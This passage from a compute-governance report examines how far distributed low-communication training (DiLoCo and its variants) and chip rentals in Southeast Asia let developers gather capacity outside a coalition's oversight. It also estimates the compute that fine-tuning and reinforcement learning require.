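A link that fast has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but is cheap compared with the data centres. Most of the cost is digging, at about $53,000 per kilometre. The cable and switches would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and another $150 billion for the chips.

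The design's one weak point is its assumed batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, 17 times that of DeepSeek-V3. The run is larger than the 2 × 10^28 FLOP that Epoch AI had given as the limit for using one campus efficiently, and it works on paper because larger batches mean fewer updates and so fewer data exchanges between sites. The batch size is extrapolated from published research. If it is too optimistic, the sites would have to exchange data more often, which would also be a problem for a single campus.

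Laboratories have already trained models across several sites, though they say little about the distances. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5. This example matters most for a coalition because the run was close in size to the largest known one. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis says that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

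Transformer also argues against scattered training. Companies keep building giant campuses even though they struggle to find enough electricity for them, which suggests that splitting a run has serious drawbacks. This is reasonable evidence that companies prefer one site, but weak evidence about how much computing they would lose with several, because other advantages of a single campus, such as fewer points of failure, could explain the preference equally well. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread their largest clusters, above 10 gigawatts, over several locations.

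The same method gives a rough price for connecting B's sites. Suppose one company owns them all and uses them for a run of Grok 4's size, with the same proportions between model, data and batch as in Epoch AI's design. The model would have about 7 trillion parameters, and each update would take 14 seconds. To keep the exchange between sites to 5% of that time, each link would have to carry about 170 trillion bits per second, which four pairs of fibres can do. If the ring were also 4,800 km long, it would cost about $270 million at American prices, a little over 4% of the roughly $6 billion that 200,000 H100s cost.

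The run would take about 101 days, compared with 96 on a single campus. The coalition should therefore count B's chips almost in full if one company owns all of B's sites and can get permission to dig.

### How training with little communication works

Laying fibre makes sense for a company that will keep its sites for years. A developer who rents chips from many operators for a few months would probably have to use existing connections, which are much too slow for an exchange at every update. Low-communication training gets around this by letting each site make several updates on its own between exchanges.

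The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google researchers published in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of updates, H, often 30 or 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which shows how its own training has changed the model.
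4. The sites send each other these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the averaged change to the model it started the round with, and the next round begins from there.

With M sites, the average in step 4 is

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (starting parameters − the site's new parameters)

In step 5, DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and adds momentum, so that part of the previous round's change carries over into the next. According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, this gives much better models than having the sites simply adopt the average of their models.

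Since the sites exchange data once every H updates, the amount they send falls by a factor of H. The original experiments used up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

However, the sites still send everything at once, and their chips wait while the data travels. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into parts and exchanges one part at a time while the chips go on training. It also rounds the numbers it sends to 4 bits each. Epoch AI estimates that, in total, this reduces bandwidth about 100-fold compared with an exchange at every update.

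Developers can compress the data much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each group of chips divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. Each group also saved what it had left out and added most of it to its next set of changes, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually be large enough to send.

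If the sites training B's 7-trillion-parameter model exchanged 4-bit numbers once every 30 updates, the traffic at each site would fall from hundreds of trillions of bits per second to about 140 billion. That would fill 14 business internet lines of 10 billion bits per second each, which would probably cost little next to the $2.9 million a month needed to rent 2,000 chips at $2 an hour. If the sites exchanged data only every 500 updates, one line would be enough. But nobody has published a test of either setting on a model that large.

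### What scatter costs in extra computing

Sites that train separately learn from different text, so their copies of the model drift apart. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different groups of chips point in almost perpendicular directions. Averaging M perpendicular changes of equal length gives a change shorter by a factor of √M, so the average of 16 groups moves the model only about a quarter as far as each group moved its own copy. The researchers compensated by averaging the lengths and directions separately. This helped a great deal with 16 groups, though the model was still slightly worse than with eight.

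Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary training and with DiLoCo, using one, two, four or eight groups and the same amount of text each time. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two groups, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. It also did better at 4 and 10 billion parameters, as Charles and colleagues had predicted from the smaller models.

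A developer needs a lot of extra computing to make up for even a 1.1% difference in loss. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer with eight groups would need about 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same quality.

Nobody has measured the penalty for 100 sites. Epoch AI extends the figure by assuming that the penalty grows by another factor of 1.5 each time the number of groups rises eightfold:

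penalty = 1.5^(log N / log 8)

This gives a penalty of about 6 for 10,000 groups, the figure Epoch AI reports, and about 2.5 for B's 100 sites. Both are extrapolations from experiments with at most eight groups and fairly small models, and Epoch AI calls its own calculation naive.

The figure of 2.5 may be too high. The gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training shrank as the models grew, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger than those that Charles and colleagues tested. Later methods also seem to do better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used eight groups to train a 9-billion-parameter model, which averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, but did slightly worse on images (55.3 against 56.2). Their 2-billion-parameter model was behind ordinary training on text after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) but slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against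 64.5).

Scattered training also loses less time to hardware failures, because a failure stops only one group of chips. In a simulation with 150,000 chips, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight groups spent 98% of their time on useful work, compared with 88% for one large group. But they assumed that each chip fails once a year, which is more than five times the rate of interruptions that Meta reported for Llama 3, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

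The penalty could also be higher than 2.5. With 100 groups, each would train on only a small part of the data in a round, and the perpendicular changes that weakened the average at 16 groups would weaken it more. The formula also assumes that the same relationship holds from eight groups to 100.

### What developers have trained over the internet

Several start-ups have trained language models on chips in different places, linked by ordinary internet connections. The table compares three of these runs with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The FLOP figures use six operations per parameter per token.

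| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's run was larger by | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 times | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 times | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (one data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 600 times | 65.6% |

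The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s in groups of eight. The groups alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and exchanging data for about eight, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence so far that the method works for larger models. It used up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s, and anyone could join. The groups trained for 20 minutes per round and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues published batch sizes that imply a run of about 80 days. The model did better than Llama 2 on MMLU but worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues point out that the two models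 used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scattering the chips. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was about three years behind the frontier.

The internet connections in this run were probably faster than Lidin and colleagues report. They give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But each group's compressed changes came to about 2 gigabytes, and downloading them from 19 other groups at that speed would take ten minutes. At 500 megabytes per second it would take 75 seconds, close to the 70 they measured. If the limits were really in megabytes, each group had a connection of about 4 gigabits per second, which is normal for a data centre but not for a home.

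Home computers are harder to use. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for consumers, about one seventieth of that. A home computer also can't hold a large model; a copy of DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up more than a terabyte. Pluralis Research, another start-up, therefore splits the model between machines, so that each processes a few layers and passes its results to the next. By compressing these results up to 100-fold, it trained a model with 8 billion parameters, and later one with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines. Splitting the model gets easier as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines pass on but quadruples the computing they do in between.

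### Will these runs reach the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

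Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop training across scattered sites soon. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, and that exchanging data during training would double the size again. Since training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, the two steps together would allow about 256 times as much computing. That comes to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of a near-frontier run today. To match Grok 4, developers would need further savings or faster connections than INTELLECT-1 had. Ege Erdil, also of Epoch AI, was more pessimistic and told Transformer that he thought the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers.

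The larger obstacle, according to Epoch AI, is getting enough chips. It compares internet training with two projects that gathered computing power from many owners:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- The machines that secure Bitcoin cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

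Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines, while Folding@home relies on goodwill, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much payment matters. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, but are unlikely to use frontier amounts of computing this decade. Large companies have little reason to contribute, because they can afford data centres that train more efficiently.

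Results published in 2026 have improved methods more than scale. Covenant-72B, which appeared in March, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range of runs Epoch AI had already counted in December. If growth continued at 20-fold a year, the largest training run over the internet would reach about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but one run from early in the year can't show whether growth has slowed.

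Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April, matters more for data centres than for volunteers. Groups of chips no longer wait for each other. Each group sends parts of its model in the background to a central program, which waits briefly and then averages whatever has arrived. Douillard (2026) reports that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way with eight groups in four regions of the United States, over connections of only 2 to 5 billion bits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training across the same sites, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would have bought more bandwidth.

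The models in this research are still small. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, another 2026 paper, replaces the exact average with an approximate one that tolerates delays and dropped connections, but the largest models in its experiments have only about a billion parameters.

### How much country B's chips count for

If B needs 2.5 times as much computing to train a model across scattered sites as it would on a single campus, its 200,000 chips are equivalent to about 82,000 on one campus. The table shows B's position under different assumptions, at 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, with country A for comparison.

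| Case | Penalty | Worth on one campus (H100-equivalents) | Run equivalent to Grok 4's | Near-frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, as good as one campus | 1 | 200,000 | 96 days | 10 days |
| B, one owner with fibre | 1.05 | 190,000 | 101 days | 10 days |
| B, low-communication, penalty estimated for 8 groups | 1.5 | 133,000 | 145 days | 14 days |
| B, low-communication, extrapolated to 100 sites | 2.5 | 82,000 | 236 days | 24 days |
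| B, low-communication, extrapolated penalty for 10,000 groups | 6 | 33,000 | 19 months | 58 days |
| A, one campus | 1 | 50,000 | 13 months | 39 days |

B has four times as many chips as A, so it is ahead unless the penalty is above 4. On the best available guess, B could match Grok 4's run in just under eight months, which is within the nine months that a run can usefully last.

The number of sites that a developer needs is even more revealing. The formula for the penalty can be turned round to give the number of B's sites that would be enough for a given run:

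- for a run equivalent to Grok 4's in nine months, 84 sites;
- for a near-frontier run in 90 days, 20 sites;
- for a near-frontier run in nine months, 5 sites.

The last figure is fairly reliable, because researchers have tested eight groups many times and the penalty for five is only about 1.4. The first figure depends entirely on the extrapolation. A coalition worried about near-frontier runs should therefore treat a handful of medium-sized data centres as if they were one campus. It can't yet tell whether B's sites would be enough for record runs.

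On this evidence, total capacity with a discount is the better measure of what B's hardware could do if a single developer had all of it. Counting only the largest campus gives 2,000 chips, which is too low by a factor of at least 16 under any of these assumptions. Counting total capacity without a discount gives 200,000, which is too high by a factor of 2.5 under the extrapolated penalty.

### Owners, chips and contracts

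A developer who wants to use B's sites has to persuade their owners first. In a run that anyone can join, the developer also has to check the work. Contributors to Covenant-72B could have copied each other's changes or skipped the training, so Lidin and colleagues tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model, and paid contributors through a blockchain. On average, 24.4 groups submitted changes in each round, and the run used changes from 16.9 of them. About 30% of the submissions went unused, partly because the organisers kept some groups in reserve.

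A developer who rents the chips doesn't have this problem, because it runs its own software on them. But the hundred sites may have different kinds of chips, which may run at different speeds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with two generations of Google's chips, where the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest before they added more variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When the central program averaged each result as soon as it arrived, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait for the slower groups kept the chips busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

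Both generations came from the same company and ran the same software, so the test provides little evidence about a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. Sites also differ in memory, and a site that can't hold a copy of the model can't take part in DiLoCo. Epoch AI regards mixed hardware and trust between contributors as hard but solvable engineering problems.

Contracts are probably the tighter limit for a record run. A developer that needs 84 of B's 100 sites has to find 84 operators willing to rent out their whole sites for nine months, at about the same time. If 25 of the hundred had already promised their chips to other customers, the remaining 75 would need almost ten months for a run equivalent to Grok 4's. Low-communication training makes this somewhat easier, because groups can join late or drop out without stopping the run. At least 70 different groups took part in Covenant-72B at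 some point, though no more than 20 contributed to any one round. But the run loses a group's computing power when that group leaves, and Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen their training schedule when fewer groups took part than planned.

Renting from a few large operators would be much simpler. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing for a frontier model, even when several locations are combined. If one of these companies owned 20 of B's sites, a developer could get enough computing for a near-frontier run in 90 days with a single contract.

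## How much uncovered capacity one customer can rent

To rent enough capacity for a frontier training run in a single contract, a customer needs an operator with tens of thousands of unreserved chips. Many of the world's chips are never for rent because companies such as Meta buy them for their own use. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Far fewer must be free for a new customer at any moment, because operators have already leased most of those 9 million.

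The best-documented large renters are Chinese developers that rent chips in Southeast Asia, apparently mostly in Malaysia. US rules stop them from buying the most advanced American chips at home, so journalists and researchers have tried to find out how many they rent abroad.

### From installed chips to available ones

A data centre full of chips can have none available to rent. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites a finding by the investment firm Natixis that only 16% of data centres in Southeast Asia are self-built, compared with 48% in the United States. The other 84% use co-location, in which customers bring their own servers, so a developer who wants chips there has to rent them from a tenant or buy its own.

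Operators that rent out chips may want customers to commit for years. According to the Brazilian news site iG, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed in early October 2026 to pay Oracle $7 billion over five years for the equivalent of 100,000 modern AI chips, with 30% paid in advance. The deal collapsed within weeks. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Oracle cancelled it after US officials expressed concerns. iG also mentions press reports of pressure from Beijing.

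At the price of about $1.60 per chip-hour, a developer could rent 21,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for a near-frontier run, for about $73 million. But on Tencent's terms, it would have to rent them for five years at a cost of $1.5 billion and pay $440 million of that in advance. MiniMax, by comparison, spent $141 million on all its research computing in a year. A developer could use the chips for other work after the run, but only a rich company could sign such a lease.

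Operators can't afford to leave many chips unrented. Natixis cites a cost model in which a cluster of B200s, bought mostly with debt, must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If every operator in country B just broke even at that rate, about 40,000 of B's 200,000 chips would be free on average, or 400 at each site. After the extrapolated penalty for training across 100 sites, they could do about as much training as 16,000 chips on one campus. That is enough for a near-frontier run in about four months if the same chips stay free throughout, but many of them would probably be free for only a few days between customers.

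Price also depends on the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a source who said that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, was asked to pay 30–50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Chinese developers have reason to accept such terms because a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 internationally, reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China.

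Nvidia's own conditions reduce what Chinese customers can get. It reportedly requires operators to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers, so an operator with 10,000 chips rented to such customers can rent at most about 9,600 to Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and has neither confirmed nor denied it. The quota applies worldwide but does not affect existing leases, so a company that signed early can keep chips that a newcomer could no longer get. Nvidia has also more than halved its list of authorised buyers in Asia.

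One Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Some operators might therefore withdraw chips from the market, while others might offer non-Chinese customers better terms. A French or Brazilian developer could then find more chips for rent in Malaysia than before, even though Chinese developers find fewer. The number of accelerator-months one customer can rent therefore depends on the kind of customer.

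### How much China rents abroad

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year. According to iG, IFP estimated that three quarters of that remote capacity was in Southeast Asia and that the share from abroad would rise to 31% by the end of 2027. Natixis cites slightly different IFP figures: 23% in 2026, 32% in 2027 and about two thirds in Southeast Asia.

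IFP's total includes chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power rented from foreign clouds. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays the South China Morning Post, the total was 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which about 1 million were rented abroad. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. The forecast predates the US rule of November 2026 that restricted such rentals, so the 2027 figures are probably too high.

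IFP calls rented computing "difficult to measure". Chinese companies can rent chips from a cloud company or lease space in a data centre, directly or through an intermediary. The operators rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, and the Chinese companies disclose very little.

Natixis estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. The true share could be anywhere between the two, and neither figure separates AI chips from ordinary servers.

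Other estimates of the number of rented chips are fairly close to IFP's. In May, King estimated that Chinese use was at least 670,000 H100-equivalents. In November, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough for frontier training, which it defines as those with at least about 2,000 chips.

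Estimates of remote access as a share of China's computing agree less well. ChinaTalk put it at more than a third in April, but a new model in November put it at about a fifth. If 1.2 million chips are no more than a fifth of the total, China has at least 6 million H100-equivalents, well above IFP's 4.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April, counted chips from every source and found only 2.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same number by estimating how much computing China's AI companies needed. The April chip-count article lists uncertainty about remote access and smuggling as its two main sources of error.

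If IFP is right, Chinese companies rent about 800,000 H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia. That would be enough for almost 40 near-frontier runs at once, each taking 90 days. But 800,000 is the total for all Chinese companies, and the accelerator-month measure is calculated from each company's share.

Those shares are probably very unequal. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that three Johor campuses hold about 94% of the tracked overseas capacity at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to DayOne, and the third to Bridge Data Centres. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which it describes as a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk says this is probably ByteDance.

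If that customer also had 69% of the chips at Nusajaya, it would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what a run of Grok 4's size needs to finish in 90 days. Another customer couldn't do a run that size in 90 days even by renting all of the remaining 180,000 or so, but several could do near-frontier runs. Revenue is only a rough guide to a customer's share of the chips, because DayOne has other sites and its income may come from renting space instead of chips.

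### Alibaba and Megaspeed

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia chips at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL ran for Alibaba, according to five people familiar with the arrangement. The operator was allegedly Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Three people told the newspaper that Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer and its financial backer. The intelligence firm Infrawatch also found computer systems with Alibaba's name on them connected to YTL's network at the site.

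The alleged arrangement worked like this:

1. Alibaba promised a regional company such as Megaspeed that it would become a customer.
2. Megaspeed used the promise to raise money from investors and bought Nvidia chips.
3. A data-centre company such as YTL housed the machines.
4. Alibaba and its own customers used the chips remotely, over cables that ran from Malaysia through Singapore to China.

YTL Power International denied that its data centres were involved in diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and called the claims "speculative and unsubstantiated". It said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, and that it provided space, power, cooling and connections to several customers, including large American cloud companies. This doesn't show who used the chips, since a tenant could run its own machines for someone else. Alibaba has six data centres of its own in Malaysia,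 separate from the alleged arrangement.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to ChinaTalk. The Jakarta Post's *Rewriting ASEAN's AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the United States added the company to its trade blacklist on 23 November. US authorities have been investigating whether chips went to China, a separate question from whether Alibaba rented chips in Malaysia. Neither an investigation nor a blacklisting proves either allegation.

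The size of the alleged Alibaba capacity at YTL's site is unclear. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed as a whole had bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips over several years, while ChinaTalk cites reports of at least $7.5 billion. At roughly $30,000 per H100, that would buy 130,000 to 250,000 H100s. Newer chips give more computing per dollar, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher. The chips may be spread over several sites and customers.

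ChinaTalk also reports that Megaspeed once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres. At the same number of chips per megawatt as Nusajaya, that would power about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

If the account of the financing is right, Alibaba didn't need to find unused chips, because its promise persuaded investors to finance new ones. In that case, counting only the chips available today would greatly underestimate what a large customer could get with a year's notice. The limits on such a customer are its credit, the supply of chips and the time it takes to install them. A small developer, whose promise would not persuade investors, can rent only the capacity that others have left unused.

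ByteDance can also raise money on this scale. Natixis reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance for data centres in Southeast Asia. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for US permission to install 1.12 million H200s, which have the same computing rate as H100s, in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk. Approval would have roughly doubled the number of chips that Chinese companies have abroad.

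### What the reported leases could train

The table shows how much computation the reported leases and plans could provide in 90 days at 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision. A near-frontier run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Where a report mentions only "Blackwell" chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, the table counts each chip as 2.25 H100s.

| Customer and place | Status | Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Near-frontier run in 90 days? |
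|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | reported as rented | 2,300 Blackwell | 5,200 | 1.2 × 10^25 | no |
| Moonshot, Europe | in talks | at least 8,000 Blackwell | 18,000 | 4.2 × 10^25 | just short |
| Megaspeed, Malaysia | once planned | 68.4 MW, chips not stated | about 80,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | yes |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | planned | 36,000 B200 | 81,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | yes |
| Tencent, Southeast Asia | cancelled | 100,000, type not stated | 100,000 to 225,000 | 2.3 to 5.2 × 10^26 | yes |
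| ByteDance with Oracle, Southeast Asia | forecast for mid-2026 | 250,000 B300 | about 560,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | yes |

The figures come from press reports and analysts, and the customers have not confirmed them. The Indonesian lease is the one Carnegie Endowment mentions, and Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* names the customer as INF Tech. The last row is a SemiAnalysis forecast, and its quantity is especially uncertain. That quantity is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of Nusajaya, but this may be a coincidence.

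Even a start-up, INF Tech, has leased nearly enough chips for a near-frontier training run. At 30% utilisation, the run would take about a year, longer than a run can usefully last. At 50%, it would take seven and a half months. A slightly larger lease could be enough for a developer willing to wait, although a coalition that counted only 90 days of use would judge it too small. The chips that Moonshot wanted could finish the run in 107 days, even at 30% utilisation.

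Tencent's cancelled lease would have provided at least 6 million accelerator-months over five years. That is more than twice the 2.8 million at the top of the range for a newcomer that trains a model of Grok 4's size and does as little exploration as MiniMax. Nine months of the lease, or 900,000 accelerator-months, would have been enough for the training run without the exploration.

The large leases are limited evidence of what a customer can get, because of the four that would be enough for a near-frontier run in 90 days, Oracle cancelled one, two were plans and one was a forecast. The only lease in the table that a customer reportedly used is also the smallest. DayOne's revenue suggests that somebody rents on a much larger scale, but it doesn't show how many chips.

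### What the customers did with the chips

Several sources say that Chinese companies trained models on rented chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba, ByteDance and similar companies "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. TechSpot also described Chinese companies training on offshore clusters, typically made up of chips related to the H100 and the older A100. Neither source links a particular model to a particular data centre.

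ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, analyzed AI models for evidence of the chips used and found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. ChinaTalk points out that these companies could only have rented or smuggled such chips. Even if the analysis is right, it doesn't show which they did, or whether the chips were in Malaysia, Indonesia or somewhere else.

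The White House has said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand. This comes closest to linking a developer to a site, but the Tom's Hardware report on the statement doesn't name any model that Moonshot trained there. So it isn't publicly known which models, if any, these companies trained on the leases in the table, and the FLOP figures show only how much computation the chips could do.

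The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. They can still rent in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. If Carnegie is right, the customers a coalition most wants to know about may move to uncovered capacity even when they could rent covered capacity.

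Some of these customers may not have wanted the capacity for training. ByteDance needs computing to recommend videos, and Alibaba rents computing to its own customers. Moonshot's talks in Europe covered at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, almost enough for a near-frontier training run in 90 days, but according to Tom's Hardware the company wanted the chips for answering its users' questions.

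## How the gaps for fine-tuning and inference differ from the gap for training

Moonshot's talks in Europe concerned inference, which means running a finished model to get answers from it. A coalition that worries only about pre-training could ignore much of that capacity, along with any site too small for a near-frontier run. The argument for counting them is that changing or running an existing model takes far fewer chips than building one from scratch.

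Yotta's site in India, for example, has roughly 5,800 H100s. They would need 11 months for a near-frontier training run but about a day for the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They could also hold about 360 copies of one of the largest open-weight models of early 2026.

### What fine-tuning costs

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, then R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to generate example answers. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, excluding trial runs on a smaller model. An H800 has the same computing rate as an H100, so this comes to about 204 accelerator-months, 5% of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

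R1 scored much higher than V3, rising from 59.1% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and from 39.2% to 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

The published hours also cast doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took one-fifth as much computing as the base model's pre-training. To do that much in 101,000 H800-hours, the chips would have needed about 90% utilisation, even at 8-bit precision. That is implausible for work that is mostly generating answers, so the true share was probably a few percent.

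*Thomson* describes how a team at Thomson Reuters, the news and legal-information company, improved Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B in 2026. The final run took three weeks, cost less than $450,000 and used about 275 accelerator-months. The average score on 24 tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (75.7) and Claude Opus 4.8 (79.5). But the developers chose the tests, ten of which are about law, and one test of political neutrality accounts for about a third of the gain. The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

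As with pre-training, the final run is only part of the cost. The Thomson team estimates that it spent about $40 million in total, including staff and reusable research. Spent entirely on H100s at $2 an hour, that would have bought about 28,000 accelerator-months, less than half of what a near-frontier run uses.

Two more papers give chip-hours for smaller projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) covers a model for Indian languages, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) covers two small Cantonese models. The last column below shows how long the same work would take on one of country B's sites, with 2,000 H100-equivalents.

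| Project | Chip-hours | Accelerator-months | Time on one of B's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 (H800) | 204 | 3 days |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 88,000 (B200) | 275 | 4 days |
| Indic model | 53,000 (H200) | 74 | 27 hours |
| CantoneseLLM v2, both sizes | 2,000 | 3, if the chips matched H100s | 1 hour |

The Indic and Cantonese figures leave out failed runs. With its failed attempts at reinforcement learning, the Cantonese project took about 2,800 chip-hours.

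Almost any gap is big enough for work on this scale. A customer could supply Thomson's 275 accelerator-months in 90 days with about 92 H100-equivalents, though a real cluster also needs enough chips to hold the model and its gradients. DeepSeek's 512 H800s would be within the American limit on remote access, about 758 H100s. Thomson's final run used about 175 B200s on average, roughly half of what that limit allows, although the team's whole cluster of 368 would have slightly exceeded it.

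For fine-tuning, the main problem is therefore the reporting threshold, not the size of the holdout gap. An operator inside the coalition that reported every customer above 1,900 accelerator-months, a cautious way to apply the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would report none of these four projects. Covering more countries would not change that. The coalition would have to lower its threshold, and operators would then also report a great many ordinary companies.

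### How computing for reinforcement learning has grown

Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models to show how much a little extra training can improve performance. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1-high, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. Epoch AI thought the added training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer before it answered, which uses more compute for each question.

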